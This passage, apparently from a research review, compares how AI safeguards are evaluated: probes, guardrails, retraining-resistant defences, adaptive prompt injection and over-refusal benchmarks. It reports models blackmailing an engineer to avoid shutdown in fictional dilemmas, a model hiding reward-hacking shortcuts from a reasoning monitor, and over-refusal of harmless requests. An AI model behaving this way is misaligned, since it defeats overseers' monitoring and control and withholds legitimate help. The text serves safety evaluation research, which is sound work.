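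In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared activation probes with language models at detecting conversations where a bad answer could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using synthetic conversations, and tested them on six outside data sets. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used about a millionth of the computation.

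At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. The probes did better at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which would be acceptable for a first check that passes suspicious cases to a second.

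Both methods had advantages in this test. McKenzie and colleagues optimised the language models' prompts extensively. But GPT-4o had labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes could learn how GPT-4o applied the label "high-stakes", while the prompted models had to rely on a description. The probes overtook the best prompted model when they received additional examples from the test data sets' development portions. McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune the language models on the same examples, so that result doesn't show which method makes better use of them. They also acknowledge that their search for good training settings was incomplete and that a fuller one might change the rankings.

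Cunningham and colleagues made a more equal comparison. They trained every classifier on the same 70,000 prompts, half of which were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The separate models they used came from the same family as the model being guarded. They scored each classifier by the share of harmful prompts it caught, averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, and gave the range below 1% as much weight as the range above it.

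| Classifier | Extra computing, as a share of the guarded model's | Separate models with similar results |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe on a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Guarded model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | About equal to one costing 25% |

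With equal compute, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer have clear advantages. The probe with an added question may have none, since a separate model at 3% compute would probably also score between those at 2% and 9%. The company withheld the true compute figures for commercial reasons, and some of the figures used here are only illustrative. The retrained layer would still have an advantage if they were moderately wrong.

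The first two rows also show how easily a weak probe could reverse the conclusion. Both probes use the same trained weights, but one averages activations over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt hardly affects its score. The other takes the highest value of a moving average. A researcher who tried only the first probe would have found that even the smallest separate model was better.

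The separate models could have been stronger too. Cunningham and colleagues trained each on an amount of data proportional to its size, and say that longer training or other techniques for small models might shift the comparison back in favor of separate models. The attack data came from people trying to defeat other classifiers, so the results don't show which method would better withstand an attacker who knew about it.

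### Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues compared probes against prompted Gemini models for detecting cyberattacks. The table shows three of the classifiers. AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, designed the second.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Probe found by AlphaEvolve | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| Benign security prompts flagged | 14.1% | 5.4% | 11.4% |
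| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 9.7% | 13.7% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 4.8% | 99.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.5% | 32.1% | 63.3% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.04% | 2.53% | 6.18% |

The better probe wrongly flags fewer short benign prompts than Gemini but misses more attacks of most kinds. We can't tell from these figures which detector is better, because their false positive rates differ. Gemini returned only a verdict, so Kramár and colleagues had no threshold to adjust. But they could have set the probe's threshold to match Gemini's false positive rate on one type of traffic and compared the misses there.

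The paper's text says another probe outperforms all the language models, but in the main table that probe's error is 2.50%, higher than that of either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest error on separate validation data. For Gemini, they used a prompt their colleagues had supplied and tried eight others without significant improvement. The extra attempts gave the probes only a small advantage. Choosing the best starting point lowered the weighted error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while changing from the simplest design to the best lowered it by 3.9. Unequal data is a bigger concern, because the probes learned from prompts that security experts had labelled, while Gemini received only instructions.

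Kramár and colleagues compared probe designs with equal amounts of tuning. They repeatedly drew 100 trained versions of each design from their results, selected the best on validation data, and recorded which design had the lower test error. The probe they selected for further work beat the simple linear probe every time, but beat AlphaEvolve's probe only 51% of the time. Reporting only the single best version of each would have made one of these last two, equally good designs look better than the other.

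The comparison should also include training costs. Another probe reached an error of 2.38% after training on very long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve's probe had nearly as low an error without any long training prompts, but the search that produced it also used compute.

A company doesn't have to choose between a probe and a language model. If the probe checks everything and passes a fraction f of requests to the language model, the cost per request is

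total cost = cost of probe + f × cost of language model.

If a probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute and passes 5% of requests to a language model that uses 100%, together they use 5.1%. Cunningham and colleagues cut compute more than tenfold this way without a significant loss of accuracy on their test. Kramár and colleagues found that passing 8% of prompts from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide and overlapped. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* also combines probes with separate classifiers.

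These savings may weaken security. In the version Cunningham and colleagues tested, the language model never receives a request that the probe classifies as safe, so an attacker only has to get past the weaker of the two. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can't measure how much easier this makes an attack.

Classifiers that count words are an alternative to probes and take even less compute. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers that see only words or short sequences of characters, and with one that uses only the length of the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues used a word-count classifier to remove training examples whose labels could be predicted from a few words. Their probe still labelled a harmless story about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency".

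The enormous savings reported for probes also depend on already having the model's activations. A company that runs its own model has them, but a customer who uses the model through an interface normally sees only text. For that customer, the cheap alternative to monitoring with a large language model is monitoring with a smaller one.

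## Whether gains hold on new test cases

A fair baseline and equal tuning make a comparison valid for the prompts in the test, but attackers can choose other prompts. Developers often build a safeguard with published attacks in mind, and may train it on the same prompts that later appear in its evaluation. Even if they don't train on those prompts, they may use a public test to choose between versions.

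Suppose the invented company's filter catches 95% of harmful requests that resemble its training examples and 40% of the rest. If w is the share of requests in a test that resemble the training examples, then

catch rate = 0.95w + 0.40(1 − w).

On a public test where w is 0.9, the filter catches 89.5%. On a new set where w is 0.2, it catches 51%.

The undefended baseline can also change on new cases. Suppose the model's own safety training covered the public attacks, so that 10% of them succeed without the filter, compared with 50% of the new ones. If the filter catches about 90% of the public attacks that would otherwise succeed and 51% of the new ones, it lowers attack success from 10% to about 1% on the public set and from 50% to 24.5% on the new one. The filter catches a smaller share of the new attacks but reduces their success rate by more, 25.5 percentage points compared with about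 9. Researchers therefore have to test the model both with and without the filter on the new cases, because a lower catch rate alone doesn't show that the benefit shrank.

A held-out test uses cases that played no part in building or tuning the intervention. Testing a filter on a randomly withheld tenth of a data set shows whether it memorised the other nine tenths, but not how it handles attacks that the data set lacks. Testing that requires new cases collected by someone else. A held-out set also stops being held out once developers use it to pick the best version, even if they never train on it.

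A held-out test estimates average performance on one collection of cases, while in an adaptive test an attacker tries to make the defence fail. A successful attack shows that the defence has a real weakness, but a failed attack may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacker lacked skill, time or computing power.

### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. The most accurate guardrail overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that generalisation should be the main measure of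 a guardrail, ahead of overall accuracy.

Part of the gap comes from the mix of benign and harmful prompts. Accuracy counts the benign prompts a guardrail passes as well as the harmful ones it blocks. About 38% of the public prompts are benign, compared with 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A guardrail that passed everything would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points caused entirely by the different mix.

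Catch rates for harmful prompts don't have this problem. Young gives them only for the two sets combined, but the published totals limit the possible rates in each set. The ranges below depend on how many of the ten new benign prompts each guardrail passed.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
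| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard caught a far smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set than in the old one. LlamaGuard caught roughly a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and benign prompts.

Granite's small loss is only weak evidence in its favor, since a guardrail that flagged prompts at random would lose nothing on new ones. Granite also had many false positives, although Young gives the rate as 25.7% in one place and 34% in another. The difference is probably outputs with no clear verdict, because Granite sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. There is a similar gap for harmful prompts, of which Granite blocked 49.9% and allowed only 12.5%. If a company treated a missing verdict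 as a block, Granite would catch 87.5% of harmful prompts and block 34% of benign ones. If the company let prompts without a verdict through, the figures would be 50% and 26%. Qwen3Guard's false positive rate was 9%.

These false positive rates come almost entirely from public prompts. Ten new benign prompts are too few to show whether false positives also rise on new material.

The new prompts are also less explicit than most of the public ones, so the drop combines the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty. Young acknowledges that the test can't prove that any guardrail had trained on the public prompts, and that the new ones may favour attacks the author expected to work. Some new prompts apparently labelled "harmful" look ordinary, such as a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (κ = 0.89), but a guardrail that allows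 such a question has arguably made no mistake. A researcher could separate the two effects by writing new prompts as explicit as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of those, difficulty would explain most of its drop.

Young also varied the instructions given to five of the guardrails. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one point across seven versions of the instructions, which Young takes as a sign that it had learned general concepts of harm. Yet it lost more accuracy on new prompts than any other guardrail with published figures, so stable accuracy across instructions is poor evidence that accuracy will hold on new prompts.

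### Durable safeguards for open-weight models

When a model's weights are public, a safeguard also has to withstand new attempts to retrain the model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards that their developers had reported survive retraining. RepNoise scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful questions. TAR combines unlearning with training meant to make the unlearning hard to reverse.

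RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code used the examples in the same order every time, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the order and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was about as harmful as a model given the same attack without RepNoise.

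Qi and colleagues found the same problem with TAR. In the original evaluation, the model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions after two of the attacks, which is no better than guessing, and about 45% after a third. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run scored above 60% for every attack, close to the model's score before TAR.

The original results fell within the range of the repeats, so they were accurate as single runs. But an attacker who has the weights can repeat the attack and keep the best model. If one run succeeds 30% of the time, five independent runs give an 83% chance of at least one success. Reporting the best of several attacks is therefore reasonable here. Reporting the best of several defences on the same attacks exaggerates their benefit, because the developer has to release one version before the attacks happen.

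Some of TAR's apparent success came from the format of the test. When Qi and colleagues asked the first version the biology questions in its usual chat format and took the answers from its full responses, its score rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any retraining. The model had therefore kept some of the knowledge the safeguard was supposed to remove.

TAR's second version did not have this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that it also lost more of its general ability than the original evaluation had suggested. A fixed set of benign tasks, like a fixed set of attacks, can make a safeguard look better than it is.

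TAR's main reported result was an average over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on retraining with the same data set. Two of the 28 used a less resource-intensive form of retraining that largely defeated the safeguard. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 28%, only slightly above guessing, even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

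Qi and colleagues' results show that a single run of each attack is too little evidence to claim that a safeguard is durable. But they examined only two methods, so their results don't show that durable safeguards are impossible. The data filtering tested by O'Brien and colleagues withstood 10,000 steps of retraining, twice as many as TAR's developers had claimed.

### Attackers who adapt

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 re-test of twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, but in the re-test, attackers who adapted to the defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

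A defence that eventually fails may still be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. On a hosted service, every attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the attack. If each attempt carried an independent 5% risk of losing the account, an attacker would have a 60% chance of completing ten attempts but less than a 1% chance of completing a hundred.

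This argument is much weaker for open-weight models. Nobody monitors the attempts, and one person who succeeds can share the altered model with everyone. Qi and colleagues accept that making attacks harder can have value, but want developers to specify what a safeguard withstands. They compare this to a rating for safes, which certifies that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly report how many attempts and how much computing power an attack needed with and without the safeguard. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks doesn't provide that information.

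Many researchers can't afford a thorough adaptive test, which takes skilled people as well as computing power. Beyer and colleagues found that even one standard automated attack was too expensive for most university groups to run on a full data set. But some of the problems above take little work to fix. Young wrote only 145 new prompts, and reporting the most successful attack's result alongside the average requires no extra testing. Researchers with a small budget can reasonably run a smaller test if their paper also makes a narrower claim.

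Defences outside the model may hold up better against adaptive attacks, because an attacker who fools the model still has to get a forbidden action past a separate set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against such rules before it runs. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in simulated applications, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent.

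| Application | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, so it was probably a weak attack. A real attacker who knew about Progent could still use the standard attack wherever it worked better. Taking the more successful attack for each application gives a mean success rate of 4.8%, still far below 25.8%.

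Some of that reduction may have come from the agent doing less of everything. On Slack, Progent cut completed tasks by more than half. In the workspace application, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, but it still halved the number of completed tasks. The clearest evidence for the defence comes from banking, where attack success fell by 90% with no loss of completed tasks. Across the benchmark, Progent needed about 15 times as many language model calls.

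Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds similar tools, but they say only that their result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat. They tested one weak model on eight user tasks per application, with one type of adaptive attack. Progent also restricts only the agent's actions, so an injection could make the agent write a misleading summary without breaking any rule about its tools.

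### Training on cases like the test

Safety training can also improve a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three scenarios.

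The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which an AI behaved well. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate dropped to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

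A much smaller data set worked better. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on its 3 million tokens matched the best result on the test, which had taken about 85 million tokens, and produced the model that did best overall in the audit.

The advantage also depended on revising the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, training on the advice conversations left misbehaviour at 19%, close to the original rate. A researcher who had tried only the unrevised conversations might have concluded that training on advice doesn't work.

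Kutasov and colleagues compared many data sets on the same dilemmas, so those dilemmas were no longer a fully held-out test, even for the advice data. The audit is better evidence, although Anthropic designed it as well. Both models in the study had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, which rules out the common problem of models having seen the test cases during that training.

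The comparison of released models is less convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training data may explain only part of the difference.

Later training can also erase a gain. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But that round also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easy test of whether the improvements would last. In a separate project on automating this kind of safety training, Anthropic did not test whether gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. It also cautions that its evaluations are only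 proxies for real-world misalignment.

### Shortcuts that disappeared from the reasoning

Training can also hide a problem from the test meant to measure it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks (ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended), accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

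According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The penalty changed what the test measured, as did the safety prompt whose wording caused errors in a keyword scorer.

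Google also ran a comparable baseline in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have become more common during training anyway.

Keeping such penalties away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) reports experiments on open models trained with a KL penalty, a common way to discourage a model from drifting far from its starting behaviour. With this penalty, the models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly. A KL penalty doesn't single out mentions of shortcuts, so developers who never penalise those mentions still need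 to check the solutions.

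## Experiments on refusals, lost accuracy and running cost

A safeguard that works against new attacks can still make the model refuse harmless requests, give worse answers, or use several times as much computation per answer. Researchers have measured refusals more often than the other two effects. Their results depend heavily on which harmless prompts they choose and on what they count as a refusal.

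### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in video games or private facts about fictional characters. It also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by changing as few words of the safe ones as possible, to catch models that answer everything. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it.

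In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process. A language model wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones likely to trigger a refusal, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. Because newer models refused fewer of them, Cui and colleagues also made a harder set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three large or recent models had refused.

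Selecting prompts this way also selects labelling mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could be harmful. If 1.8% are harmful, and models refuse 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones, then 14% of the refused prompts are harmful and models are right to refuse them.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 benign prompts from refusal benchmarks and found the older benchmarks close to saturated, so they hardly distinguish current models from one another. Some newer benchmarks cover a single field. For example, *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research.

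Papers that name the same benchmark may use different prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. It then averages the two refusal rates, so each XSTest prompt counts 4.5 times as much as each OR-Bench prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses all 250 safe XSTest prompts but gives the benchmark's total size as 550, whereas Röttger and colleagues describe 450.

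These refusal rates differ from the false positive rate of a deployed system because the test prompts were chosen for looking dangerous, and few real requests do. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals. A sample of ordinary conversations is closer to real traffic, but it usually comes from another product's users and contains few sensitive requests. Researchers may also keep only conversations that someone has labelled safe, which removes harmless requests that looked borderline. To estimate its own rate, a company needs the refusal rate for each kind of request and the share of its traffic that each kind makes up, and neither type of test provides those shares.

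### Refusals, partial refusals and worse answers

Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway. Asked how to kill time at an airport, Llama 2 said it couldn't promote harmful activities, then suggested ways to pass the time. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. They count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if it is inaccurate, so a safeguard that made every answer wrong would show no over-refusal on this test.

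Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, tested seven jailbreak defences across seven models. They counted a partial refusal as a refusal when the request was harmless and as compliance when it was harmful. Both choices make a defence look worse than the opposite choices would, but they are reasonable, since half an answer can still help an attacker and a lecture still irritates a legitimate user.

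### Eleven defences on six models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured safety, over-refusal, accuracy and running cost together. They compared their coverage with that of ten earlier works: four papers that introduced defences (LlamaGuard, SmoothLLM, Self-Defend and ICD) and six benchmarks, including XSTest, OR-Bench and Mai and colleagues' USEBench. According to their table, at least eight of the ten did not measure running cost. They chose the ten works to show what their study adds, so this is weak evidence of how common the omission is.

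They tested 11 defences on six small open models. They measured safety with XSTest's unsafe prompts, and over-refusal with its safe prompts and ordinary queries from the public Open Assistant collection. The paper lists 250 unsafe and 200 safe XSTest prompts, but the original has 200 unsafe and 250 safe. This seems to be a writing error, not an experimental one, because the reported rates include 0.5% (one in 200) for unsafe prompts and 0.4% (one in 250) for safe prompts. The rates for ordinary queries also move in steps of about 0.4 points, which fits roughly 250 queries better than the 1,000 mentioned in the paper.

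The table shows six of the defences, averaged over the six models and counting only full refusals.

| Defence | Unsafe prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Ordinary queries refused | Text generated, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 5% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Self-Defend (the model examines the request first) | 2% | 43% | 27% | 1.1 |
| Self-Exam (the model checks its own answer) | 17% | 13% | 4% | 1.1 |
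| SmoothLLM (several altered copies of the prompt) | 17% | 9% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Perplexity filter (blocks improbable text) | 18% | 17% | 44% | 1.1 |
| Retokenization (splits words unusually) | 21% | 19% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Self-Paraphrase (rewords the request first) | 26% | 5% | 4% | 1.2 |

The partial refusal rates aren't comparable between models. With Self-Defend, Qwen2 has 52.4% full and 53.6% partial refusals. These add up to more than 100%, so the partial figure must include the full refusals. Mistral has 80.8% full and 0% partial refusals, so its partial figure can't include them.

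Several defences led models to accept more unsafe prompts than they did with no defence. Self-Paraphrase had this effect on five of the six models and Retokenization on four. ICD, which shows the model examples of refusing, and PriorityGoal, which tells it to put safety first, each had it on three. So did Self-Reminder, another safety instruction, though only five models could use it. The largest increase came from Self-Paraphrase on Llama 3.1, where acceptance rose from 7.5% to 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing often keeps the harmful intent. It may also remove the wording that would have prompted a refusal.

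Some of the smaller increases are probably noise. LlamaGuard only checks finished answers, so it shouldn't make a model accept more unsafe prompts. Yet acceptance rose by about two points on two models. Other changes of that size are equally doubtful.

The safety test also puts some defences at a disadvantage. XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain questions, whereas the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM target attacks that add strange strings of characters. Their small benefits here are therefore weak evidence of how well they stop those attacks.

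The perplexity filter's refusals are a more serious problem. It refused 43% to 45% of ordinary queries on every model, but 12% to 20% of XSTest's safe questions. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest. They still call rule-based defences such as this one "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, largely because the filter barely changed accuracy on benchmark questions. Those questions are carefully written, while real users send fragments and misspellings, which a perplexity filter may score as improbable. A developer who followed this advice with the same settings would refuse more than 40% of ordinary queries.

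Mai and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter. Attack success, accuracy and false refusals were the same with and without it on all seven models. The two teams probably used different thresholds, so the name of a defence isn't enough to predict how much accuracy it loses or how many false refusals it causes.

SmoothLLM slowed responses far more than any other defence, raising the average response time on Llama 3.1 from 12 seconds to 75. PriorityGoal added about 780 tokens to each prompt, yet average response times fell by 1% to 30%, depending on the model. The answers were shorter, and models process input much faster than they generate output.

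Refusals make these running-cost figures harder to interpret. Retokenization reduced the amount of text generated, perhaps partly because refusals are short, and a system that refused everything would generate even less. The perplexity filter blocked 44% of queries before they reached the model, which should have reduced the average amount of text generated, but the average rose by 9%. The averages may leave out blocked queries, in which case they measure text per answer rather than per request.

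### Lost accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also tested the accuracy of three of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Self-Defend left Llama 3.1's score at 81%, but it cut Qwen2's from 80% to 50% and Mistral's from 55% to 1%. PriorityGoal cut Qwen2's to 2%. An average across models would hide how much a defence's effect on accuracy varies from one model to another.

LlamaGuard had almost no effect on accuracy in mathematics, but accuracy on health questions fell from between 42% and 53% to about 15%, and on law questions from between 24% and 31% to about 9%. It may have blocked many answers as medical or legal advice, since it only checks finished answers and can't make the model reason worse. However, it refused only 2% to 3% of ordinary queries on these models, and the published accuracy scores don't separate blocked answers from wrong ones.

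Accuracy can also change because a model starts or stops following the required answer format. In Mai and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 18% on general-knowledge questions without a defence and 50% after a form of safety training called SafeUnlearn. They attribute the gain to better formatting, not greater ability.

SafeUnlearn also shows why measuring accuracy is no substitute for measuring over-refusal. On Vicuna, another small open model, it lowered attack success from 56% to 4%, averaged over six kinds of attack. Accuracy went from 48% to 49%, but refusals of harmless-looking and borderline prompts rose from 11% to 40%. Reporting only attack success and accuracy would have hidden that increase. Half of the prompts in the refusal test were labeled "controversial", so some of those refusals may be defensible.

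Mai and colleagues combine their three measures into one index,

index = [accuracy × (1 − attack success) × (1 − false refusals)]^(1/3).

The reported score is 0.63 with no defence, 0.65 with SafeUnlearn and 0.31 with CST, another form of safety training. These scores aren't directly comparable because the first averages all seven models, while SafeUnlearn ran on two of them and CST on one. Recalculating from the published rates gives the two SafeUnlearn models a baseline of about 0.49, so their gain is 0.16 rather than 0.02. Llama 3, the model given CST, starts at about 0.81 and loses 0.50. Its refusal rate on the harmless-looking prompts rose from 19% to 95%, its accuracy fell by four points, and it became slightly easier to attack.

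In a few cases safety and usefulness seem to improve together. Adding a safety reminder to GPT-4's prompt cut average attack success from 34% to 11% and raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, but false refusals also rose from 9% to 22%. Mai and colleagues found that GPT-4's reasoning was 34% longer with defences that modify the prompt, which may explain the higher accuracy. The right baseline for testing this would be a neutral instruction to think carefully, since it might give the same gain without the extra refusals. O'Brien and colleagues provide a better example of improving safety with little downside. They removed hazardous knowledge by filtering training data, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities.

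### Refusals triggered by position and wording

Safety training can teach a model to refuse whatever resembles its training examples. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train models to resist prompt injections. Injected instructions usually come after legitimate text, so the researchers put two harmless questions in one prompt and scored each separately. These are the results for general-knowledge questions from MMLU:

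| Model and training | First question: refused / correct | Second question: refused / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.5% / 68% | 4% / 62% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6% / 60% | 90% / 5% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% / 55% | 34% / 29.5% |
| Mistral, none | 2.7% / 45.5% | 2.3% / 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% / 29.9% | 62.2% / 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% / 30.8% | 89.6% / 3.8% |

Performance fell most on the second question. On the first, Mistral refused no more often after training, but its accuracy fell by about 15 points because it gave more wrong answers. An over-refusal test would not have detected this drop.

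Refusing the second question is a mistake if a user typed both questions, but if the second arrived inside a web page, the training is meant to make the model ignore it. StruQ separates trusted instructions from other text, so a fair test has to put both questions in the trusted part.

Li and colleagues also tested guardrails on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. LakeraGuard, a commercial filter, wrongly flagged 58% of these, compared with 9% of ordinary safe prompts. The two sets contain different prompts, so this gap can't be attributed to the words alone, although the abstract describes increases of this size as the effect of inserting a single trigger word. A better comparison in the same paper removes the words from the 113 prompts. LakeraGuard still flagged 48%, so the words account for about 11 points of the 49-point gap. For another filter, ProtectAIv2,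 they account for 30 of 40 points.

Testing only ordinary safe prompts could also have misled a developer into thinking that SecAlign training made the model more helpful. On Llama 3, the training lowered refusals of those prompts from 2% to zero but raised refusals of prompts with attack-related words from 7% to 16%.

### Guardrails on real conversations

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guardrails on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. They took safe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using only those that WildChat's creators had labelled safe, which should make false positives less likely. PolyGuard-8B, which they single out as the best-balanced guardrail on prompts, still wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones. At that rate, a service receiving a million benign requests a day would wrongly block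 about 91,000 of them.

Guardrails made errors more often when classifying the model's output. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which had the most balanced error rates, wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe reasoning and missed 13.7% of unsafe reasoning. For final answers, those rates were 14.8% and 10.6%. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 had many more false positives than misses, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard had the opposite pattern.

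If a company checked all three stages and these rates applied to benign conversations, it would wrongly flag at least 16% of them, and about 35% if the errors were independent. The real figure could be lower, because some of the safe answers in the test are refusals of harmful prompts, and blocking a refusal doesn't affect legitimate users.

Xin and colleagues used a harder set of 417 benign prompts, each matched by topic to a harmful one. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 5%, InjecGuard 6% and GradSafe 12%. The most common errors concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, one supposedly benign prompt asks how to access a cash machine remotely.

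The paper also reports the filters' running time and cost. Per conversation, LlamaGuard took 0.03 seconds, GradSafe took 41 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 took 7.2 seconds and cost about one cent. The paper's text gives these times in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which is far more plausible for o3. At a million conversations a day, o3 would cost about $9,600 a day. The expense may be acceptable for a small, high-risk service, but few users would wait seven extra seconds for every answer.

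### Requests from security defenders

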